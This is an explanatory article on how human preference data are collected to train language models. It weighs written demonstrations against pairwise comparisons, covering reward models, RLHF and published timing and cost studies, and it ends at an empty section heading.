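# Comparing Responses or Writing Them: Collecting Human Preferences to Train Language Models

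## Demonstrations, comparisons and how each trains a model

A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict how a text continues, but that skill alone does not make it a useful assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a strong model with no further training the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. To train a model that answers the question and stops, developers need data about what people want. People mainly supply it by writing responses for the model to imitate or by comparing finished responses and picking the better one.

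A prompt is the text a user sends to a model, such as "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." A labeller, a person who produces or judges responses for training or testing a model, can write the poem. That poem is a demonstration, an example of the response the model should have returned. The labeller can instead read two poems that models have already produced and say which is better. That judgement is a comparison. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, gave this prompt to two commercial models. One poem, in tidy couplets, has a goldfish who finds endless wonders in a small round bowl. The other rhymes more loosely, mentions the three-second memory and has the goldfish looking forward to fresh flakes or perhaps a castle. There is no answer key for which is better, but a labeller can still have a view within moments of reading them.

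Labellers sometimes also rate a response on its own, for example 4 out of 5. Developers mostly keep these ratings as supplementary information and train on comparisons.

### Training on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate demonstrations. The developer feeds in a prompt followed by its demonstration, and adjusts the model so that each successive word of the demonstration becomes more probable. The model has already been trained the same way on web pages, but this time the text was written for the purpose. A demonstration shows one acceptable response in detail, but not which of its words mattered or what a slightly worse response would look like.

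In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. During supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model on the full set of demonstrations 16 times. It was already overfitting after the first pass, meaning that its predictions of demonstrations it had not seen were getting worse, yet people liked its responses more with further passes. Supervised fine-tuning directly trains a model only to match labellers' wording, and this result suggests that a closer match does not always make a response better in a reader's eyes.

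### Turning choices into scores

A comparison provides no new text to imitate, so the usual method uses comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, whose scores are then used to train the language model. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, its prediction of how much people would like the response. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from the fine-tuned language model by replacing the final layer, which outputs words, with one that outputs a score.

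Labellers never supply these scores. Training has to infer them from choices, using a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ, the sigmoid function, converts any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Training then looks for scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to reducing this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

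loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores the first goldfish poem 2 and the second 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the first. If the labeller does, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, using the natural logarithm. If the labeller prefers the second, the difference is −1, σ(−1) is about 0.27, and the loss is about 1.31.

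Either way, the training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's. The size of the adjustment equals the probability that the model had assigned to the other outcome, which is 0.27 when the label agrees with the prediction and 0.73 when it does not. A label that disagrees therefore has nearly three times the effect. This helps when the label is right and the model is wrong, but it also means that a careless mistake on an easy pair has more effect than a correct label would.

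Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per labelling session by asking labellers to rank between four and nine responses to one prompt. A ranking of four yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. These pairs overlap heavily, so 36 pairs from one ranking are much less informative than 36 separate judgements. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from each prompt together.

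### Why a "chosen" response can still be poor

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Replacing scores of 2 and 1 with 102 and 101, or with −7 and −8, leaves every probability and loss unchanged. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) state the general property that the data determine the scores only up to a constant shift. Ouyang and colleagues chose the shift that gave the labellers' demonstrations an average score of zero.

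The shift is harmless for the next stage of training, which depends only on which of the possible responses to a prompt scores higher. But the comparisons don't record whether a response is good enough. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that every response the labeller sees may be wrong, and one of them can still go into the dataset as the chosen one.

For example, one prompt used to test InstructGPT was a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 answered that eating socks gives a taste of enlightenment. InstructGPT answered that some experts think a sock helps the brain out of its altered state. Neither response points out that nobody needs to eat socks. If a labeller had to choose between them, the dataset would record the choice just as it would record one between a good poem and a slightly better one.

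### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The developer then uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though people often use the name for the whole sequence. During this step, the reward model's scores replace the labellers' judgments.

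A stand-in has errors, and hard optimisation tends to find them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score, so that training maximised

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the response, π(y|x) the probability of that response under the model in training, and π_SFT(y|x) its probability under the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response far more probable than it used to be, that response needs a much higher score to be worth it. So demonstrations go on mattering after the comparisons take over, since they determine both where this stage starts and what holds it back.

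The developer can then repeat the cycle, asking labellers to compare responses from the improved model. Comparisons are called on-policy data when the responses come from the model being trained or a recent version of it. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The best known of these, direct preference optimization, is still based on the Bradley–Terry formula.

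### Where the method came from

The underlying idea dates to 1927, when Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* described how to place handwriting samples or children's drawings on a scale of excellence, a quality no instrument measures. Thurstone started from the fact that the same observer, looking at the same pair on different occasions, gives different answers. How consistently the observer prefers one sample indicates how far apart the two are. If an observer prefers one sample 99 times in 100, the two lie far apart on the scale, and if 55 times in 100, they lie close together. An observer who always gave the same answer for each pair would reveal only the order of the samples. The scale's zero point was arbitrary, as it is in the reward model.

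Thurstone built the scale on the normal curve. At about the same time, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo reached the formula that reward models now use while working on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace this history in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* and note that the normal and sigmoid curves usually give very similar results. In the 1952 version, each item has a positive strength, and the chance of preferring one item to another is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Using the logarithm of each strength as the item's score gives the sigmoid formula above.

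Bradley (1982) recalls in *Paired Comparisons* that interest in the method came from taste testing, where responses are subjective and tasters tire, so it helps to give them only a few samples at once. In one of the original examples, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues combined the formula with modern reinforcement learning. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better one, typically within a few seconds. A neural network learned to score behavior from these choices, while a simulated robot learned to earn higher scores. After 900 comparisons, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright. It is unclear how anyone would write a scoring rule for a backflip by hand, and a person cannot easily demonstrate one for a body so unlike a human's.

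Other researchers applied the method to summarising text, and in 2022 InstructGPT extended it to instructions of every kind. About 40 contractors produced the human data. The training sets had the following sizes:

| Training stage | What labellers supplied for each prompt | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Total prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A demonstration | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
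| Reward model | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

The number of ranked pairs was about ten times the number of prompts in the reward model's row. The demonstration count overstates how many separate pieces of writing there were, because the researchers built several training examples from some of the labellers' instructions by reshuffling the sample answers. Many demonstrations were also very short. For prompts that labellers wrote, the median length was 18 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so "writing a response" often meant writing about a line. Most demonstrations answered prompts that labellers had made up, while most comparisons concerned prompts from real customers, so anyone who uses InstructGPT to weigh writing against comparing is looking at two different mixes of tasks.

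Labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and this result made the method standard. By late 2026 RLHF had become one part of a longer training process. In Lambert's account, supervised fine-tuning teaches format and basic instruction-following, comparisons shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning is used for problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. AI systems now make many of the comparisons too. The proportion of human to AI judgements used to train the latest models is not public.

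### The claim to test, and three limits

The usual argument for comparisons is that telling a good response from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions for why comparison data work so well. This difference in difficulty is called the generation–verification gap. The argument combines several claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

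One argument for collecting comparisons is that comparing two responses is faster than writing one. That seems almost certain per item, at least for short responses. But a choice between two responses conveys at most one bit of information, and a demonstration conveys far more, so comparisons may not be the cheaper way to improve the model.

Another argument for comparisons is that they are more consistent. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. This is evidence for using comparisons over ratings, but little evidence for using them over demonstrations. Consistency would need a different definition for demonstrations, since two good poems about a goldfish need not share a line.

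People can also compare responses they could not have written. The backflip is a clear example, because anyone can see whether the robot landed upright. A proof or a medical explanation is harder to judge, because a reader who could not have written it may also miss an error in it.

Even if all of this holds, comparisons have limits that come from how developers collect them. One is coverage, or how well the prompts and responses that people compared represent those the trained model will receive and produce. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that poor coverage caused the sock answer, since few of their training prompts contained a false premise.

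Another limit is that people disagree, and a single score per response cannot represent their different preferences. The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same response. Among InstructGPT's training labellers it was about 73%, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. (The match with the 73% in the worked example is a coincidence.) The two judges in Bradley and Terry's 1952 pork-tasting data also disagreed. One chose the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons and the other in 7 of 10, and combining their choices made the three diets look much alike.

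Another issue is whose choices the data represent. InstructGPT's labellers were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia. They followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers, the prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, and most comparisons had only one labeller.

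## Choosing between writing and comparing: time, cost and consistency

"Comparing is easier" can mean that choosing the better of two responses is easier than scoring each out of 5, or that it is easier than writing a response. Nearly all the direct evidence concerns scoring. Researchers have given people the same items to compare and to score, and measured errors and times. For writing, there are only a few measurements and some plausible arguments, although the choice between writing and comparing determines how a developer splits a labelling budget.

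### Comparing against rating

A score from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values, while a choice between two items can take only two, and anyone who has the scores can work out the order. But concluding that ratings can never do worse than comparisons assumes that people compare two things by privately scoring each one and checking which score is higher.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested that premise in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 participants, split at random between two versions of a task. One version asked for numbers, such as the age of a person in a photograph, the count of misspelled words in a paragraph or the distance between two American cities. The other version showed the same questions in pairs and asked which had the larger answer.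 To make the results comparable, the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. They counted a tie as half an error, the average for a guess.

Five of the tasks had right answers. For the other two, rating advertising taglines and judging how relevant images were to a search, "error" means how often people disagreed with each other. The times are medians for the whole task.

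| Task | Items | Error when comparing | Error when rating | Time when comparing | Time when rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines | 10 | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 25 | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 8 | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 10 | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 16 | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
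| Pitch of piano notes | 10 | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of images | 20 | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had fewer errors than ratings converted into comparisons in all seven tasks, so people don't seem to compare items by privately scoring each one. If they did, the two methods should have been about equally error-prone. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, later built a statistical test for this question that assumes almost nothing about how people choose. They also found that direct comparisons and converted ratings follow different distributions.

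The size of the advantage varies a lot, though. It is largest for distances, where a person may know which of two pairs of cities is further apart but have little idea of the mileage. It is smallest for taglines, at two percentage points. Taglines are also the task most like judging a chatbot's response, since both involve open-ended text with no right answer.

The times need more care. Ten taglines require ten ratings, but they make only five pairs if each tagline appears once, so the comparison version may have been quicker partly because it asked for fewer answers. The paper does not state how many pairs each person saw. There are signs that it was more than half the number of items. Twenty-five circles do not divide into pairs, and for three of the tasks (spelling, distances and piano notes) the researchers went on to fit a model that works only if a chain of comparisons links every item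 to every other. If everyone saw the same pairs, such a chain needs at least one pair fewer than there are items. Dividing the times by both counts gives a range:

| Task | Seconds per rating | Seconds per comparison, if each item was in one pair | Seconds per comparison, if a chain linked the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines | 34.2 | 50.2 | 27.9 |
| Areas of circles | 7.2 | 7.8 | 4.1 |
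| Spelling mistakes | 65.6 | 36.0 | 20.6 |
| Ages from photographs | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Distances between cities | 19.1 | 10.5 | 5.6 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 13.4 | 13.2 | 7.3 |
| Relevance of images | 9.3 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

Comparing saves a lot of time per answer on spelling and distances, whichever count is right. Rating spelling requires laborious counting, and rating distances requires a number that most people don't know. For taglines, circles and image relevance, a comparison would be slower than a rating if the lower count is right. This is not very surprising, since a comparison involves looking at two things. Comparing didn't save the researchers any money, because each participant earned 20 cents for either version.

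### How one bit can be enough

Fewer errors per answer do not settle which method gives better estimates, because each answer also contains less information. Shah and colleagues worked out how the two effects trade off. Suppose there are d items, each with a true quality, and n answers spread evenly over them. If the random error in a rating has standard deviation σ_c, the best possible method estimates the qualities with an expected squared error per item of

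d σ_c² / n

For comparisons, they used Thurstone's model. A labeller perceives the difference between two items with a random error of standard deviation σ_o and reports only which item seems better. The expected squared error is then

C × d σ_o² / n

where C depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise, but not on the number of items or answers. Doubling the number of answers halves the error either way. So if one method is better for a given task, it stays better however much data the developer collects, and the thing to find out is how noisy each kind of answer is. A follow-up, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, extended the result to a wider family of models that includes Bradley–Terry.

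The theorem does not locate the break-even point. The 2014 paper proves only a lower and an upper limit for C, and these differ by a factor of at least 400,000. A calculation for a single pair is more informative. Imagine a labeller who could report the perceived difference as a number, and another who reports only its sign. The second labeller's answer contains this fraction of the first one's statistical information about the true difference:

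φ(t)² / ( Φ(t) (1 − Φ(t)) )

Here t is the true difference divided by σ_o, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at t, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of t. For two items of equal quality, the fraction is 64%. It falls to 13% at t = 2, where about 98% of answers would favour the same item, and to 1.5% at t = 3. Recording only "A" or "B" therefore loses about a third of the information on a close call and almost all of it on an easy one.

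One comparison requires reading the same two items as two ratings. Each rating has its own error, so the difference between the two has variance 2σ_c². When the items are close in quality, the comparison is more informative than the two ratings if σ_o is less than about 1.13 times σ_c. If people compared items by privately scoring each one, σ_o would be 1.41 times σ_c, and the two ratings would be more informative. Comparing is therefore better only if people judge a pair more accurately than they would by subtracting one private score from the other, and the error rates above suggest that they do for some tasks.

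Shah and colleagues checked this on the three tasks with suitable data. They repeatedly drew five people from each version of a task, estimated the true answers from their responses and scaled all values to run from −1 to 1. For distances, the average squared error was 0.17 from comparisons and 0.33 from ratings. For piano notes it was 0.44 and 0.51, a small gap given how much the results varied between draws. For spelling it was about the same, at 0.36 and 0.35. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately on all three tasks. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance, they scored 0.55 against 0.09 for distances, 0.51 against 0.30 for notes and 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling. Order is the more relevant measure for a reward model, which is mainly used to rank responses to the same prompt.

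They advise running a pilot first, collecting a few answers in both forms on items whose correct answers are known and measuring the noise before committing to either form. This is harder for poems and advice than for city distances, because poems and advice have no known answers to check against.

### Paintings and captions

Two small studies from 2026 timed the same contrast on more subjective material. The same laboratory ran both, and they came out differently.

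In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to rate ten paintings and make ten comparisons between paintings, then analysed the five whose answers varied enough. These five took an average of 10.7 seconds per comparison and 27.3 seconds per rating, which the paper describes as a 60% saving. However, participants rated each painting for both beauty and liking, and the paper gives identical times for the two. If the 27.3 seconds covers both scores, a comparison saves only about a fifth of the time per score. The paper also reports that the correlation between people was 30% lower for comparisons than for ratings.

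They also estimated the labour needed for 1,000 paintings. Five ratings of each painting would take about 38 hours, and five comparisons of each about 15. They expect ten comparisons per painting to give predictions comparable to those from ratings, but this would take about 30 hours, reducing the saving over ratings to 21%.

In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight people judge how well captions described images. A rating took 10.2 seconds on average. Choosing the better match between two captioned images took 9.5 seconds, and so did choosing between two captions for one image. Only five of the eight people were faster at the first kind of comparison than at rating, and only four at the second. Minni and colleagues still count this as support for comparing, arguing that people had twice as much to read and so must have decided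 faster. That may well be true, but a developer also has to pay people for the time they spend reading.

People agreed with each other more often when comparing captions than when rating them, partly because the captions in many pairs differed widely in quality. There is fairly good evidence that comparing is more accurate than rating for quantities that people find hard to express as numbers, but little evidence for text. The claim that comparing is faster has weaker support, and depends on how much people have to read.

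### Comparing against writing

None of these experiments asked anyone to write anything, and few studies have timed both writing and comparing. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, a 2021 OpenAI paper on summarising whole books, reports that comparisons were about three times as fast to collect as demonstrations for the same kind of text. This is a useful rough guide, but there is no reason to expect the same ratio elsewhere. People have to read the passage whether they are writing a summary or comparing two, which makes the difference in time smaller. With a short prompt and a long response, there is little shared reading and the ratio could be much larger.

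Comparing could also save less time, or even take longer than writing. Many of InstructGPT's demonstrations were only about a line long, and someone who knows the answer can write a line in less time than it takes to read two model responses of several paragraphs each.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, measured effort instead of time. They wanted a robot arm to learn to carry a cup of coffee upright and away from a laptop and a person. Twelve people watched pairs of simulated movements, picked the better one in each pair, and answered a standard workload questionnaire. The researchers compared these answers with those of 12 other people from an earlier study, who had corrected a robot by physically guiding its arm. Physical demand scores averaged 3.8 for choosing and 31.7 for guiding.

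That gap has little bearing on writing, which is not physically demanding. Overall workload was 17.4 for choosing and 24.2 for guiding, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small (p = 0.21). Without the physical item, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7 (p = 0.66). The study therefore found that choosing took clearly less physical effort, but it did not find a clear difference in mental effort. With separate groups of 12, it could have missed a moderate one, and showing a robot a movement may take less thought than writing an essay. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that choosing takes little thought just because the answer is a single click.

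The effort also depends on how the developer sets up the comparison. In some conditions, Merker and colleagues told participants which aspect of the movement the robot was uncertain about, such as its distance from the laptop. Participants found the choices easier in those conditions and reported a lower workload. A labeller asked only to pick the "better" response must first decide which qualities matter.

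### Why writing may vary more

Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models gives a different reason for comparing, which is consistency. Many of the researchers at first preferred demonstrations because each one contains much more information, but they came to see that even skilled labellers write very differently from one another. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate all of this writing, including the worst of it. Nor can the model learn by imitation to write better than the best labellers. The researchers argued that labellers probably differ less when they compare two responses, and that the reward model soon learns to give bad responses low scores.

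This argument mixes two kinds of variation. Differences in style, such as one labeller writing a rhyming goldfish poem and another writing free verse, are harmless and perhaps welcome. But when some labellers write careful explanations and others write careless ones, the model learns some carelessness. Only this second kind of variation counts against demonstrations, and the argument includes no measurement of how common it is. The researchers also hedged the claim about comparing, reasonably, since InstructGPT's labellers disagreed on about 27% of comparisons.

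The argument is stronger when it is about how easily a developer can correct poor data. A developer can ask three people for the same comparison and take the majority answer, but can't combine three poems that way. To catch a poor demonstration, a second person has to read it and then reject or edit it, so the developer pays for judgement as well as writing. Still, discarding the worst tenth of the demonstrations would remove much of what worried the Llama 2 researchers, at a cost closer to that of reading than of writing.

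### How the time grows with length

Comparing has a reputation for speed partly because some studies used very short items. Christiano and colleagues used video clips of one to two seconds, and their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per pair. A whole experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

Comparing text takes longer. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 professional annotators read conversations of three to five turns and chose between two possible next responses. A judgement took 56 to 57 seconds on average, even excluding long pauses. The material was harder in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), where four annotators compared long responses to deliberately challenging questions about a source document, such as a news article or a research paper. One comparison took 419 seconds,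 or about seven minutes.

| What people compared | Time per comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Video clips of 1 to 2 seconds | 3 to 5 s | Christiano and colleagues |
| Image captions | about 9.5 s | Minni and colleagues |
| Paintings | 10.7 s | Bethi and colleagues |
| Responses in a short conversation | 56 to 57 s | He and colleagues |
| Long responses about a document | 419 s | CH-Wang and colleagues |

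These studies differ in more than response length, so the table does not isolate the effect of length. But the slowest comparison takes roughly a hundred times as long as the fastest, with most of the extra time presumably spent reading and checking, and it still yields at most one bit of information. Writing also gets slower with length, so long responses alone do not make demonstrations a better choice than comparisons. But labellers are unlikely to get through hundreds of pairs an hour when the responses are long.

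Annotators spend some of that time on comparisons that yield no preference. He and colleagues let annotators answer "neutral", which they did in 31% of the judgements about helpfulness and 44% of those about harmlessness. If a developer can use only the clear choices, the time per usable comparison rises from just under a minute to about 83 seconds for helpfulness and 100 seconds for harmlessness.

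Once annotators have done the reading, asking them for more can add little time. In a study by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators took 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons, only 9% longer than when they just chose a response. But the added time depends on the form of the extra question. In a study by He and colleagues, people explained each decision aloud while watching a replay of their own actions, which added about five minutes to a one-minute judgement.

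### What 1,000 hours would buy

Suppose a developer has 1,000 hours of labeller time to spend on either short conversations or long responses about documents. The measured time per comparison is 57 seconds for the conversations and 419 seconds for the long responses. Assume that writing takes either three times as long as comparing, as in the book project, or ten times as long, which is a guess for tasks where composing is much harder than reading. Assume also that one person produces each item, that nobody checks it, and that training the labellers and generating the model's responses cost nothing. For generating responses, this is close to the truth, since CH-Wang and colleagues found the cost of running the models negligible compared with that of the people.

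| Material | Comparisons | Demonstrations, if writing takes 3 times as long | Demonstrations, if writing takes 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | 63,000 | 21,000 | 6,300 |
| Long responses about documents | 8,600 | 2,900 | 860 |

At the ratio of three, the type of material changes the yield more than the choice between writing and comparing does. Switching from long responses to short ones multiplies the number of comparisons by about seven, but this is a saving only if the developer wants the model to produce short responses.

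The least realistic assumption is that labels go unchecked. He and colleagues had three people judge every conversation. At that rate, the 63,000 judgements cover 21,000 pairs, which equals the number of unchecked demonstrations at the ratio of three. Demonstrations also need review, but reading a response adds proportionally less to the cost of writing it than two more judgements add to the cost of the first.

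Vendors rarely publish their prices, so converting hours to money requires another assumption. At $60 per labeller hour, including the vendor's margin, the whole budget is $60,000. A comparison then costs about $0.95 for short conversations and $7 for long responses. If a demonstration takes three times as long as a comparison, it costs about $2.85 or $21. The comparison prices are in line with Lambert's textbook, which puts one piece of human preference data at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and an AI model's judgement at under a cent. At the ratio of three, writing is worth its price only if one demonstration improves the model at least as much as three comparisons do.

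## Choosing between writing and comparing: how good the trained model can become

Whether one demonstration is worth three comparisons depends on how well the model already writes. A model that cannot yet follow instructions can learn a lot from a few thousand good responses. Once it writes about as well as the labellers, it learns little from more of their responses.

### The skill ceiling on imitation

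If supervised fine-tuning worked perfectly, nobody could tell the model's responses from a random sample of the labellers' writing. Their average quality would equal the labellers' average, which is lower than the best labeller's. In practice a model can do slightly better than this average, because a developer can have it always output the most probable next word, which tends to leave out one-off mistakes. But nothing in the training favours responses better than the ones in the data.

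Comparisons can favour responses that are better than those the labellers usually write. Suppose a model imitates its labellers perfectly, so that the quality of its responses follows a bell curve around the labellers' average. If a labeller sees two responses at a time and picks the better one, the picks will average 0.56 standard deviations above that average. If training then raises the model's typical response to that level, the next round of picks will be better again, without the labellers writing anything more. Progress slows when the responses become too alike, and training can go wrong when labellers miss errors.

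### Summaries that beat the originals

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that training on comparisons could make a model write better summaries than the people it had imitated. They first trained OpenAI models to imitate the summaries in about 123,000 Reddit posts, each summarized by the person who posted it. They then hired labellers to compare pairs of summaries and used the choices for RLHF. The comparison dataset they released has 64,832 entries.

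Labellers compared the models' summaries with the posters' own. They chose the model's summary 61% of the time when the model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on comparisons, but only 43% of the time when it was ten times the size and trained only to imitate. A perfect imitator would have scored about 50%. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons even more often. These summaries tended to be longer, but labellers still preferred them about 65% of the time after the researchers adjusted for length. Labellers also rated summaries out of 7, and gave full marks to 45% of this model's summaries, 23% of the posters' and 20% of those from an imitation-only model of the same size.

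The posters' own summaries were not a demanding standard, though. In one post, a 20-year-old asks for tips before a first ever date, a bicycle ride to the beach. The poster's summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship" and leaves out the cycling. The trained model's summary includes both the cycling and the request for tips. The experiment shows that models can outperform the people they imitated, but it doesn't show whether they can outperform the labellers who judged them, because the labellers were not asked to write summaries. The better models had also learned from comparisons as well as demonstrations, so the study doesn't show what Stiennon and colleagues would have achieved by spending the same money on better-written summaries.

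The 6.7-billion-parameter model also seems to have learned something fairly general from the comparisons. It had no training on news summaries, yet its summaries of news articles were almost as good as the reference summaries in a standard news dataset.

### Why Meta moved its labellers to comparing

In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 team reached this limit with labellers it was paying to write good demonstrations. The team had started with public collections of demonstrations, but got better results by setting aside millions of these and using several thousand that it commissioned instead. It stopped commissioning them once it had 27,540. The researchers then compared the labellers' responses with the fine-tuned model's by hand on 180 examples, and were surprised to find that the model's were often competitive. They shifted more of the labelling effort to comparisons, and eventually collected about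 1.4 million, or 51 for every demonstration.

The check was small, and the team did not publish how many of the 180 the model won or whether the reviewers knew which response was which. It is decent evidence that more demonstrations of the same quality would have added little, but weaker evidence that collecting comparisons was the best alternative, since the team could also have hired better writers.

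### Why should a reward model help?

The usual way to train on comparisons is to fit a reward model to them, then use it to score new responses that the language model writes. In most published tests, this works better than direct preference optimization, which does without a reward model. That is odd, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and no person expresses a new preference when it scores new responses. Direct preference optimization ought therefore to do at least as well.

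Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, began by proving that, under ideal conditions, the two routes lead to the same place. A language model gives every response a probability, and the logarithm of that probability can serve as a score. The direct route puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and looks for the language model that best explains the labellers' choices. The longer route looks for the reward model that best explains them, then for the language model that earns the highest average score plus a bonus for variety. The solution to that last problem is

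π(y|x) = e^r(x,y) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y a response, r the reward model's score, and Z(x) whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives log π(y|x) = r(x,y) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and the language model predicts the labellers' choices exactly as the reward model did.

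If the available reward models and language models can express the same set of scores, and training finds the best of each, then training a reward model first leads to the same language model as training directly on the comparisons. This holds however many comparisons there are and however badly they cover the possible responses. With some further assumptions, it also holds when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

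### Five explanations that fell short

The experiments came out differently. Swamy and colleagues used the same Reddit summarisation task and models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and kept the two routes as alike as they could. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the language model, with one extra layer, and learned from the same comparisons. Both routes trained the language model with direct preference optimization. In the longer route, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new training pair.

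With GPT-4o as the judge, the longer route won by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the lead stayed about the same as the researchers varied the number of comparisons. The longer route could even improve a model that had already trained directly on the comparisons, with no extra human data. Additional training steps did not account for the difference. The researchers considered several explanations, some of them from earlier papers:

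| Possible explanation | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from the current model are valuable in themselves | Where the labels on those responses come from | A reward model trained on the old comparisons supplies them, so they add no information about people |
| Direct training fails to stay close to the starting model | Both routes with the same penalty | The gap remained, though this may be part of the story |
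| Extra examples make a good model easier to find, even if they are redundant | Nearly three times as many examples for the longer route | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Comparisons of responses from a single model | The longer route still improved a directly trained model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar responses | Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar responses | The reward model did better on both, so the advantage begins with familiar ones |

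The last result replaces one unanswered question with another. Two networks with the same starting point and the same training data should be equally accurate on familiar responses, unless one has something harder to learn.

### The generation–verification gap

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a network can learn to judge responses more easily than to write them. To judge routes through a maze, for example, a model needs to learn only that a good route reaches the exit without going through a wall, but to find routes, it needs to know which way to turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones, so a given set of comparisons may be enough to train a good judge but too little to train a good writer. Once there is a judge, the second stage needs to consider only those language models that are best according to some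 simple judge, a much smaller set than all possible language models.

When picking the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the model that wrote them did nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. This is one sign that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

If this explanation is right, the longer route should lose its advantage when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. Two experiments tested this. The first cut the summaries to two words, which leaves the writer almost nothing to plan, and used GPT-4o to make the comparisons. The advantage shrank to about one point at most. The second kept normal summaries but replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how much of a reference summary's wording reappears in the same order. A judge must know each post's reference summary to apply this measure, and anyone who knows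 it can copy it out. The longer route gave no improvement in this experiment.

The ROUGE-L result is more convincing than the one from two-word summaries. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve, which could also explain the small gain. With ROUGE-L there was still room, since an extra pass of direct training raised the scores slightly. The theory also predicts that the gap between the routes will close once there are enough comparisons to train the writer fully, but nobody has seen that happen, and the gap stayed constant at every size tested. The evidence comes from one task and fairly small models, and the researchers say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

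Both routes in this work learned from comparisons, and it did not test an alternative in which people spent the same time writing responses. The results are a good reason to train a reward model once the comparisons exist, but they don't show that a developer should collect comparisons in the first place. They also concern a gap between two things a network has to learn, which is separate from whether a person finds it easier to judge a legal argument than to write one.

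### When the right response never appears

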